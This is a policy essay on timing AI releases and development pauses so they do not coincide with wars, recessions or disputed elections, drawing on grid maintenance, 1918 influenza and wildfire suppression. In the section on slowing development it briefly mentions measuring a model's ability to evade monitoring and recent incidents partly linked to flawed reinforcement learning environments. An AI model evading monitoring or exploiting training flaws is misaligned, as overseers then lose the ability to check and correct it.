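American planners now have a similar worry about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Department of War's *National Defense Strategy* has a section on the "simultaneity problem", the possibility that opponents will act in several regions at once, by agreement or because one sees an opening. The department released it on 23 January 2026 (McBrien, *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy*, 2026).

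The strategy's main answer is for allies to spend more on defense. NATO members have promised 5 percent of national income, and the department expects that allied forces could then deter several opponents, even if those opponents acted together. The spending would increase the capacity to cope with a war, but opponents would still choose when it started. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, objects that the strategy claims to put the greatest threat first while also promising to deal with the lesser ones.

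In *Strategic Sequencing, Revisited*, Mitchell (2024) proposed that the United States help Ukraine inflict a strategic defeat on Russia before China was ready to attack Taiwan. He thought the United States had already wasted much of the available time, since it had cut military spending in real terms and would need 6 to 18 years to replace some of the weapons it had sent to Ukraine. He also considered the option of attacking Iran first, as the weakest opponent, and warned that a wider war could draw forces away from Europe and Asia.

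Five weeks after the official strategy appeared, the United States joined Israel in a war on Iran, which tested Mitchell's warning. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) reports, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that American forces used more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles, and received only 172 new ones in the 2026 fiscal year. At that rate, replacing 1,000 would take almost six years. CSIS estimates that interceptor stocks will recover in 2029, provided the war does not resume.

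CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimates that the war also used about half the stock of three important munitions and a third of several others, all of which the United States would need in a war with China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026), the Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and President Trump reportedly called off a major attack in July because of a shortage of interceptors. On 10 November, as Trump considered resuming the war, Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026) still described a few stocks as critically short.

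It is less clear that this makes a second war more likely. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won't undercut deterrence of China* (2026) argues that Xi Jinping would also have to weigh China's economy, the readiness of an army he has recently purged, and the risk of nuclear escalation. It accepts that states exploit their rivals' distractions. Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023 partly because Russia was tied down in Ukraine. But such attacks have usually come during long, exhausting wars, and Brookings expects China to take smaller steps, such as building islands faster in the South China Sea.

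That is a good argument about the chance of an overlap, but it is less reassuring about the consequences of one, because the United States would enter a war over Taiwan with fewer interceptors than it had in January. In the load model, the Iran war may have lowered C until 2029 without changing the frequency of the next stress.

### Shutting power plants in spring

Power plants need inspection and repair, often for weeks at a time, and a plant that is shut cannot supply power on the hottest day of the year. Where demand peaks in summer, operators therefore schedule most maintenance for spring and autumn. Demand follows the seasons closely enough for them to plan this months ahead.

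Engineers judge such a schedule by its *loss-of-load probability*, the chance that the available plants cannot meet demand at a given time. Adding up the daily chances over a year gives the expected number of days with a shortage, and many North American planners aim for no more than one such day in ten years. The measure does not reflect the size of a shortage, so a brief shortfall in one suburb can count as much as a blackout across a state.

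A hypothetical grid has five 100-megawatt plants. Each plant has a 5 percent chance of being out of order at any moment, independently of the others. Demand is 300 megawatts in spring and 400 in summer.

| Chance of a shortage | All five plants in service | One plant shut for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.1 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Summer | 2.3 percent | 18.5 percent |

Shutting a plant adds about 1 percentage point to the risk in spring and 16 in summer, so doing the work in spring adds about 15 points less while it lasts. Researchers on civil war struggled to find this kind of interaction, but an engineer can calculate it here because load and capacity are measured in the same unit.

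The reduction in risk also depends on mild weather lasting long enough for the operator to shut the plants one at a time. If each of the five plants needs a month of work, five mild months are enough. If there are only three, the operator has to shut two plants at once in two of those months, and the chance of a shortage in those months rises to 14 percent, nearly as high as if the work were done in summer.

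Unexpected weather can undo the schedule's benefit. If a heatwave lifts spring demand to 400 megawatts while one plant is shut, the risk rises from 1.4 to 18.5 percent. Texas had a similar problem on 17 April 2006, when unseasonable heat arrived while many plants were down for spring maintenance. Several others broke down, and the grid operator ordered rolling blackouts for about two hours.

A far worse failure followed in February 2021, when a winter storm raised demand for heating and disabled gas wells and power plants at the same time. Because the storm caused both stresses, maintenance was not the main problem. But the state legislature responded partly by giving the grid operator the power to approve or refuse every planned outage.

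The operator's power to refuse maintenance outages has limits, because postponed repairs still have to be done. In May 2022 the operator asked plants to postpone maintenance during early heat, and on 13 May six of them broke down. The delay may not have caused all six failures, but if an operator keeps refusing planned outages, plants will eventually break down.

Maintenance is still the clearest success of the three fields, but it is also the easiest case. A plant repaired in April does not need the same repair in August, so the stress really has moved. Operators can also learn from each year's season, and their mistakes usually cause power cuts that last hours, whereas a government that learned about AI catastrophes by trial and error might not get a second attempt.

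### Flattening an epidemic

An epidemic is a single stress made up of many small loads, one from each patient. Distancing spreads infections over a longer period, so fewer patients need a hospital bed at once.

In the simplest model, people who recover are immune, and each early case infects R others. The largest share of the population infected at any one time is

1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

Distancing lowers the peak of an epidemic proportionally much more than the total number of infections. If each case initially infects two others (R = 2), 15 percent of the population is infected at the peak, and 80 percent catch the disease in the end. If people cut their contacts by a quarter for the whole epidemic, R falls to 1.5, the peak to 6 percent and the total to 58 percent.

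*Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch, 2007) compared 17 American cities by when they closed schools, churches and theatres, banned gatherings or took similar measures. Cities that adopted several measures early had peak death rates about 50 percent lower than the others. Their total deaths were only about 20 percent lower, and that difference was less statistically certain.

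Philadelphia reported its first civilian cases on 17 September, held a large parade on 28 September and closed public places on 3 October. St. Louis reported its first civilian cases on 5 October and acted two days later. Philadelphia took about two weeks longer to act after its first cases, enough time for infections to double three to five times, making the epidemic 8 to 32 times as large.

| Excess deaths per 100,000 people | Philadelphia | St. Louis |
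|---|---|---|
| Worst week | 257 | 31 while its measures were in place |
| 8 September to 28 December | 719 | 347 |

Few cities could keep closures and other measures in force for more than six weeks. No city in the study had a second wave while its main measures were in place, but several had one afterwards. Cities with low first peaks were at greater risk of a large second wave. St. Louis relaxed its restrictions in November, then brought restrictions back when cases rose again.

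In the model, cutting contacts by 40 percent lowers R to 1.2. The first wave then peaks with only 1.5 percent of people infected at once, and 31 percent have been infected by the time it dies out. If life returns to normal while a few cases remain, each one infects about 1.4 others and a second wave begins. It peaks at 2.8 percent, almost twice as high as the first, and the two waves together infect 65 percent of the population.

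Both peaks are far below the 15 percent that the city would have faced without distancing, so the second wave doesn't by itself mean the policy failed. The policy worked if the city's hospitals can handle 5 percent, but not if they can handle only 2 percent.

The 1918 evidence supports distancing better than it supports the claim about hospital capacity. Hatchett and his colleagues measured deaths rather than hospital crowding, and hospitals in 1918 had no antibiotics or mechanical ventilators that could run short. Some of the lives saved must have come from preventing infections altogether. The comparison between cities was also observational. Cities that the virus reached later had seen what happened on the east coast, and they tended to act at an earlier stage of their own epidemics.

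### Four conditions, and how AI compares

Timing worked best in these cases when people could forecast the stress and move it, one authority had the power to move it, and there was a free period to move it to. The table applies these conditions to a capability jump.

| Condition | Britain, 1901–7 | Power plants | Cities in 1918 | Capability jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forecastable stress | Yes, from Germany's naval plans | Usually, from the seasons | Barely, but visible within days | The general trend, but not each dangerous ability |
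| A movable stress | If the rival agreed | Yes | While measures lasted | A release, but not the knowledge behind it |
| One authority | No | In some grids | Within each city | No |
| Spare time | Several years | Spring and autumn | Weeks | Less as progress speeds up |

Forecasting may be the least serious obstacle. St. Louis did not predict influenza, but it noticed the first cases and acted in two days. Nobody can say when a recession will start either, but a government could wait until a crisis begins and then hold back new models, provided it had agreed beforehand on what counts as a crisis. If officials start debating that only when the crisis arrives, they risk acting too late, as Philadelphia did.

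It is harder to make the separation last. Holding back a model is more like closing theatres during an epidemic than repairing a power plant in April, because the model can still be released when the delay ends and researchers elsewhere have kept working.

AI differs most from the successful cases in who has authority. St. Louis gained from closing its own theatres regardless of what Philadelphia did. A country that delays its own companies' models gains much less if a foreign company releases a similar one the following month. So the closest parallel is Edwardian diplomacy, in which each settlement needed a rival's consent. Mitchell finds that the settlements that worked were narrow, usually temporary, and dependent on a shared fear. Governments that distrust each other might reach similar settlements against criminals who use AI to attack banks everywhere. They have much less reason to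 agree on delays that would make one of them lose its lead.

How much time is free of stress depends on how fast AI improves and how quickly safeguards catch up. In the earlier invented example, at least one of the two crises was under way 28 percent of the time, and a capability jump that took six months to contain came once every four years, which leaves plenty of room to keep them apart. If jumps came every six months and each still took six months to contain, there would be no free time. Containing each one within two months would free two-thirds of the year.

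## Choosing what to move: AI releases, credit, jobs and institutions

When a planner finds free time in the calendar, an AI release is the natural stress to move into it first, because a company can postpone a release with a single decision, which nobody can do with a recession. Economic and institutional measures act less directly. Most change how large a stress is or how much capacity a country has when it arrives, though a few change when it arrives.

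### What a release date controls

An AI model has three dates that someone could move: the start of training, the first use inside the company, and the release to the public. Delaying the release postpones harm by outsiders, such as criminals who would use the model to break into banks. It doesn't postpone theft of the model, accidents inside the company, or the model's use in building a better one.

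Internal use can begin long before release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that the charts in Kaplan's December paper include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A government that controlled only releases could not have influenced when Anthropic's researchers got any of them. A long hold on releases also widens the gap between internal and public models, so everyone outside the company faces a larger jump in capability when a model is finally released.

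### Holding back a release

In a *staged release*, a company first gives a model to selected users, such as security teams, and opens it to everyone later. The company sets the dates, and the delay takes effect at once. The delay is meant to let defenders use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers get it. In an August 2026 letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories called this opportunity the "defenders' window". They also expected more AI-driven attacks within months, so the window may be short. If defenders use it well, a staged release both delays and shrinks the capability jump.

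The US government has also intervened in releases. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes three cases. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

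The useful part of the framework for a timing rule is the advance notice, because an official who learns a month ahead that a model is coming can check whether the country is already under some other stress. The 19-day withdrawal also shows that a government can reverse a release if the company runs the model on its own computers. However, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. Companies have not seen the criteria, so they cannot plan around them, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government had good reasons.

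Congress could make such powers explicit. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and two other proposals would also let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026.

### Rivals, copies and queues

The main objection to delaying a release is that competitors will not wait. If someone else releases an equivalent model first, the public gets the capability then, however long the company holds back its own. Suppose a disputed election takes five months to settle and a company delays its release by six. If an equivalent appears in the fourth month, the capability still arrives during the dispute, and the other version may have weaker safeguards.

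The obvious source of an equivalent is an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the leading closed ones. The Commerce Department could not have recalled one as it recalled Anthropic's, because copies would have been on computers worldwide.

Copying can be quick even when a company tries to prevent it. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages from February to November because it feared misuse. That August, two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the largest model, trained with about $50,000 of computing. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone leaked it online about a week later.

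These cases limit how long a hold can last, but they don't rule out short ones. A ten-week hold can work if rivals need four months to catch up. Holding a model back may also slow some rivals, since developers often train models on the outputs of stronger ones and can't query an unreleased model. A rule that covers every company in a country at least removes the fear that a domestic competitor will exploit the delay.

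A rule that delays several companies' releases creates a queue of models. Suppose three are waiting, each with a load of 4, against a capacity of 10. If all three come out on the same day and their loads simply add, the total of 12 exceeds capacity and the rule causes the breakdown it was meant to prevent. The true total would probably be lower, because the models would find many of the same flaws and one repair would stop attacks by all three. Releasing them one at a time would still be safer. Six-month gaps would make the third company wait an extra year, which no company would accept, but two-week gaps would at least let defenders see what the first model could do before the second came out.

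Companies would probably need the government to organise this, because competitors that agreed among themselves on when to sell their products could be sued under competition law.

### Slowing development itself

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow frontier AI development without stopping it. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also chosen to wait 14 days before using an advanced new model to help build the next one. The company has moved the start of its next pretraining run (the first and longest stage of training) from November to January, and will delay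 it further if its safety and security work is not ready by then.

Amodei had recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's last three internal models were roughly six or seven weeks apart. A 14-day wait takes up about a third of that interval, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would be longer than the interval itself, so the company's researchers would always be working with a model one or two generations old.

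Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling the pretraining delay of at least six weeks "very substantial". Six weeks of average progress on the Epoch index is about 1.6 points, less than the typical gain from one record-setting model to the next. The delay may still be valuable because Anthropic has moved more than 100 staff to safety work, but that value comes from what they do with the time.

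In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposes a limit that several companies could share. He would base it largely on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Companies would promise not to go below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects transformative new abilities to appear when OpenAI's measure falls to between about 0.70 and 0.68.

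Models could pass through that range quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Crossing the range would take 11 months at the old rate but about seven weeks at the new one, so companies would have to agree on the milestone in advance.

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki shows that a limit on loss would miss large differences in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss but scores only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. The difference comes from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in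 which developers reward a model for solving problems.

If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) adds that Anthropic has evidence linking some recent incidents partly to flaws in its reinforcement learning environments. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the delay finding better training methods. They would then have a backlog of ideas to apply rather than models to release, and the jump when the delay ended could be larger than the one it postponed.

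Companies would also have trouble comparing their figures. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict the same paragraph equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the paragraph into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71. A company could also raise its loss on purpose. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. They still think a loss limit would be better than nothing, though weaker than other ways of slowing AI.

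Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how companies divide their computing power. Another option is to limit computing power directly, but someone would have to decide which uses count as making models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather restrict some harmless work than leave a loophole.

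The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028, two months before the next presidential election.

By the test given at the start, all of these proposals shrink the capability jump or raise capacity. They could still make a timing rule possible. A company that already has a 14-day waiting period, with auditors to check it, could extend it during a constitutional crisis much more easily than it could introduce one then.

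The strongest disagreement about slowing development concerns China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He concludes that it probably requires an international agreement, and he would pause AI research now to buy time to negotiate one. His argument is a serious objection to relying on a domestic slowdown for safety, but it is weaker against a timing rule, which needs a delay of only weeks or months while a particular crisis passes.

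### A case in detail: weaknesses in encryption

Banks, websites and phones protect data with mathematical problems that would take attackers too long to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models at both companies had helped find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

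The weaknesses do not affect the *post-quantum* standards, a newer kind of cryptography that relies on different mathematics and can replace the vulnerable kind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the US standards agency published the first of these standards in 2024 and that governments have set deadlines for switching that run to 2035. Most institutions therefore know what to switch to but have not yet switched.

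This stress has unusually clear dates. For a given bank, it starts when attackers learn a practical attack and ends when the bank finishes switching. Suppose the switch takes 24 months. If the companies published their methods and attackers could use them after 6 months, the bank would be exposed for 18 months. If secrecy delayed attackers for 20 months, the bank would be exposed for 4 months. If the bank also finished switching in 18 months, it would avoid the stress, because attackers would not yet have a practical attack.

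Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to move both dates. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They have also moved the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Anthropic was more open in July, when it published attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of the widely used AES cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use, so institutions had nothing to replace before publication.

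Secrecy protects some data better than others, because attackers can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have an attack. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, switching takes y years, and a practical attack is z years away, the data is at risk when

x + y > z.

If a hospital needs two years to switch encryption and its medical records must stay private for ten, the attack has to stay out of reach for twelve years. Restricting the results for a year or two would not be enough for those records, but it would help with a payment that needs to be secure only until it clears.

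The government wanted to do more than restrict results. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, describes a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. According to VandeHei, officials feared that China might steal the results, and it is unclear whether every company complied. Mallory Knodel (2026) makes a more modest case for restraint in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, arguing that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, since a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break the systems people use.

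The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If American researchers stopped looking, others could find the same weaknesses and keep them secret. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that she thinks the findings make it more urgent to prepare, but don't show that current encryption is failing.

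The disagreement depends partly on whether an adversary is more likely to steal an attack or to discover one. Suppose adversaries have a 20 percent chance each year of finding an attack by themselves, and institutions would take five years to switch without a warning. Then there is a 67 percent chance that adversaries have an attack before the switch is finished. Now suppose the companies' research produces a warning that cuts the switch to 18 months, but also adds a 10 percent chance each year that someone steals the results. The chance falls to 39 percent, so the research was worth the risk. If the companies stopped their research after the warning and kept their results perfectly secure, it would fall to 28 percent.

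On these invented numbers, Goldwasser is right about the research that led to the warning, and the NSA has a reasonable case for limiting further work on the same weaknesses. Her argument is strongest for research on the post-quantum standards, because if those also have a flaw, it would be much better to find it before everyone has switched to them.

The NSA published its warning on 2 December, after days of online rumours and sooner than the companies had expected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The effect seems to have been limited, but it shows that an attempt to contain one stress can set off another. Anyone who restricts a dangerous result should have a public explanation ready from the first day, in case the secret gets out early.

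### Credit and jobs

A *countercyclical capital buffer* is extra capital that regulators make banks hold in good times and let them use in bad ones. Suppose a bank has 12 of capital and 100 of loans, and regulators require capital worth 12 percent of loans, including a 2-point buffer. Defaults cost the bank 2, which leaves 10 of capital and 98 of loans. To meet the requirement without raising new capital, the bank would have to cut its loans to about 83. If regulators release the buffer, the requirement falls to 10 percent and the bank doesn't have to cut its lending.

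Central banks and financial regulators control these buffers. They usually give banks up to a year to build one, but a release takes effect immediately, as it did in Britain in March 2020. *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017) studied a similar scheme in Spain and found that, in the financial crisis, firms whose banks had built up larger buffers kept more of their credit and workers.

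The main objection is that regulators have to raise the buffer during a boom, when the danger is hard to see and banks resist. Britain therefore keeps a buffer of about 2 percent even in ordinary times. The US Federal Reserve left its buffer at zero for at least the first eight years it had one, so it would have had nothing to release. A more important limit for AI is that much of the money for data centres comes from bondholders and private lenders, whose losses a bank buffer does not cover.

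Unemployment insurance payments rise automatically when people lose their jobs, under terms that legislatures set in advance. This means no regulator has to act at the right moment and nobody has to pass a relief budget during the crisis. Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *The Importance of Unemployment Insurance as an Automatic Stabilizer*, compared American counties with more and less generous benefits. Where benefits were more generous by one standard deviation (a typical difference), the effect of a bad shock on employment growth was about 7 percent smaller, a useful but modest reduction.

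Critics' objection that benefits lead some people to look for work less urgently matters less in a recession, when the shortage of jobs is the larger problem. For workers whom AI replaces, the more serious problem is that most American states pay benefits for no more than 26 weeks, and learning a new occupation can take longer. The economist Claudia Sahm has proposed automatic payments to households that start when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. An automatic trigger saves time but can be wrong, as in the summer of 2024, when this one signalled a recession and none followed that year.

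Capital buffers and unemployment insurance reduce the size of an economic stress without changing its date. Like the Ming granaries, the buffers store capacity for later. A payment holiday changes the timing, because it postpones the debts themselves. In 2020 Congress let Americans with federally backed mortgages stop paying for up to 180 days, and they then could ask for 180 more. As with a queue of AI models, the risk is that the delayed stresses arrive together. If everyone's missed payments come due on the same day, so do the defaults, so lenders need to spread the payments out or add them to the end of the loan.

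### Preparing institutions early

A government can do work early that a constitutional crisis would interrupt, such as hiring, even though it cannot choose when the crisis happens. US federal agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a job in 2023. At that average pace, an agency that starts recruiting when a six-month jump in AI capabilities begins would get its new engineers after more than half of the jump is over.

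After the disputed US election of 2000, courts took 36 days to settle the result, which cut the usual transition period roughly in half. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 found that this delayed the appointment of important national security officials, though it did not claim that the attacks would otherwise have failed. In 2022 Congress changed the law so that both candidates can get help preparing a government if neither has conceded within five days of the vote. Similarly, an agency can name two or three deputies in advance who can take over if its director leaves.

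Emergency powers can also save time, for instance by letting an agency order urgent software repairs at power companies. The main objection is that governments misuse such powers or keep them too long. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that natural disasters of similar severity kill more people in countries whose constitutions give leaders more to gain from declaring an emergency. This is a correlation, but it is a good reason to define the powers narrowly before anyone needs them, and to make them expire unless the legislature renews them.

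Hiring, succession plans and emergency powers raise capacity and may shorten a crisis, so they are useful even if the planner guesses wrong about which stresses will coincide. But they take time to set up, so a government has to start months or years before the crisis.

### Planning around elections

US presidential elections are easy to plan around because their dates are known years ahead. The next one is on 7 November 2028, and the winner takes office on 20 January 2029. An AI company could avoid releasing models between those dates.

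Releases would have to stop for longer if safeguards are slow to catch up with a capability jump. If they take six months, a model released after 7 May 2028 will still be causing stress on election day, so keeping jumps away from both the vote and the transition would rule out releases for 258 days. With a new record every 53 days, about five record-setting models would have to wait. If safeguards took two months, the pause would start on 7 September and last four and a half months, which is still a long delay for an election that will most likely produce no crisis. It makes more sense to hold models back only if a dispute begins.

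OpenAI's video generator Sora is the best-known AI release that may have been delayed because of an election. OpenAI previewed it in February 2024. The following month Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI would not release anything if it lacked confidence about the effect on elections. But in late October another executive, Kevin Weil, attributed the delay to the need to improve the model, prevent impersonation and find more computing power. OpenAI released Sora on 9 December, 34 days after the US presidential election. The election was clearly one consideration, but there is no good evidence that it determined the date.

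A release date alone is weak evidence that a developer timed a release around an election. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, six days after the midterm elections. At the average rate of record-setting releases, there is about a one in eight chance that at least one will fall in the week after any given election.

### Which lever to use

The table compares the main options. The delays are rough estimates, and the last column assumes the planner has already checked that the stresses would do more harm together than apart.

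| Lever | Who controls it | Time before it works | What it changes | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on a release | Company or government | Days | Timing | A short crisis, with rivals further behind than the hold is long |
| Staged release | Company | Days | Timing and size | Defenders can repair flaws quickly |
| Wait before internal use | Company, with auditors | Days | Pace of development | The danger is AI speeding up AI research |
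| Limit on training | Companies together, or government | Months to years | Pace of development | Safeguards need more time and rivals will agree |
| Restricting a dangerous result | Company, with government advice | Days | Timing | A replacement exists and institutions are installing it |
| Payment holiday | Legislature or lenders | Weeks | Timing | Borrowers will be able to pay later |
| Capital buffer | Central bank or regulator | Up to a year to build, days to release | Size | Always, if raised before the crisis |
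| Unemployment support | Legislature, in advance | Weeks | Size | Always |
| Early hiring and succession plans | Agencies and legislature | Months | Capacity | Always |

### A sample timing rule

The following rule for the United States is a short version of Rule A, which holds back a capability jump only while an economic crisis and an institutional crisis are both under way.

- **Trigger:** Five days after a presidential election, the losing candidate has not conceded, and unemployment is above Sahm's threshold. The hold covers any unreleased model that beats every public model on a government test of finding and exploiting software flaws.
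- **Authority:** The hold starts automatically. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, decides which ones it covers. A company can appeal to a federal court, which must rule within a week.
- **Maximum length:** 75 days, unless Congress votes to extend it.
- **Exit condition:** The hold ends early if the losing candidate concedes, a president takes office, or a model of similar ability becomes public elsewhere. Companies then release their models two weeks apart, in the order in which they submitted them for testing.

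During the hold, security teams at banks, hospitals and utilities would have access to the models, so the delay would also make the jump smaller. The hold starts automatically because, in a disputed election, people may disagree about who has the authority to start it. It lasts 75 days, which is long enough to reach the inauguration but short enough that rivals may not catch up. The rule would do little about a constitutional crisis that lasted for years, because the hold would end first.

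The rule would have applied after one of the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024, which gives a rough idea of how often it would be used. In 2020 both conditions held, and the rule would have delayed releases for 73 days, from 8 November until the inauguration. In 2000 the result was in dispute for weeks, but unemployment was low and steady. In the other five elections the losing candidate conceded within a day or so. Congress would find it easier to pass such a rule well before November 2028, while neither party knows whether it would be the one disputing the result.

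## How the strategy goes wrong and when building capacity is better

A timing rule can work as intended and still do harm, because postponing one stress changes how other stresses build up and how people prepare for them. Some of the clearest evidence comes from forests, where crews have long tried to put out almost every fire.

### Small shocks and large ones

The US Forest Service stops nearly 99 percent of fires before they reach 300 acres, according to *The fire suppression bias*. The 1 percent that escape account for 98 percent of the area burned. Crews stop mild fires more easily than fierce ones, so the fires that escape are mostly fierce. Unburned wood also becomes fuel for a later fire.

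*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions, changing only how hard crews fought them. The largest 1 percent of fires produced 4 percent of the burned area with no firefighting and 91 percent with maximum firefighting. Maximum firefighting also raised average severity as much as a century of climate change would.

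However, the total area burned still fell. Suppose a country faces 99 small stresses with a load of 1 and one large stress with a load of 50, all at different times. If it prevents 90 of the small ones, the average load per stress rises from 1.5 to 5.9, even though the large stress is no worse. Small fires do lasting good only if they remove fuel that would have burned in a large one.

In a simulation of Mediterranean landscapes reported in *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, strong, active firefighting cut the burned area by up to about 89 percent. Suppression can therefore prevent a lot of damage, but total damage is a poor measure of the danger to a society that breaks down when a single load exceeds its capacity, because one large event then matters more than many small ones.

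Debt can build up like fuel. The economist Hyman Minsky argued that when markets stay calm for a long time, people conclude that borrowing is safe and borrow more, which makes a crisis more likely. *Learning from history* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) tested this on data from 60 countries going back as far as 211 years. Long periods of unusually low volatility in share prices led to excessive credit and predicted banking crises. But the paper's 2016 version found that volatility had little effect on currency crises. Calm therefore seems dangerous mainly where it encourages borrowing.

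A timing rule postpones stresses instead of suppressing them, so it causes this problem only if something accumulates during the delay. Unreleased models and unrepaired software can both accumulate. If a bank goes a year without a serious attack, its managers may move engineers to other work. The warning sign would be a growing number of known flaws that banks and hospitals leave unfixed during the quiet period.

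Kreider and colleagues also tested the opposite policy, in which crews fight fierce fires harder than mild ones. This policy reduced the share of each fire that burned at high severity by about 17 percent, compared with no firefighting. By analogy, a hold should cover only the most dangerous models and let the others through, so that defenders get regular practice. A staged release most resembles a controlled burn, because defenders encounter the new capability before attackers do.

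### Gaps shorter than the recovery time

Disasters are *consecutive* when a second one strikes a place that has not yet recovered from the first. In *Why We Can No Longer Ignore Consecutive Disasters*, de Ruiter, Couasnon and colleagues describe Japan's summer of 2018. The country had an earthquake in June, then floods and landslides that killed 246 people, then a heatwave, and then its strongest typhoon in 25 years. A day and a half after the typhoon, another earthquake left about 3 million people without power.

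A timing rule can create a series like this by turning a cluster of stresses into a chain. Buijs, Sauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring recovery complexity in the context of consecutive disasters*, give examples of what can run down along the way:

- **Buildings:** In Nepal, flash floods in 2017 did up to 300 percent more damage to some buildings that the 2015 earthquake had already weakened.
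- **Public money:** Mozambique was moving 30,000 families to higher ground after floods in 2007. Floods the next year displaced another 21,000 families, and the extra cost delayed the project for several years.
- **Household savings:** Filipino families who borrowed after a typhoon in 2013 and a drought in 2015–16 had to borrow again after further typhoons.
- **Willingness to help:** After an earthquake and a tropical storm hit Haiti within days of each other in 2021, some donors were reluctant to keep paying, partly because earlier aid had done little to reduce the risk.

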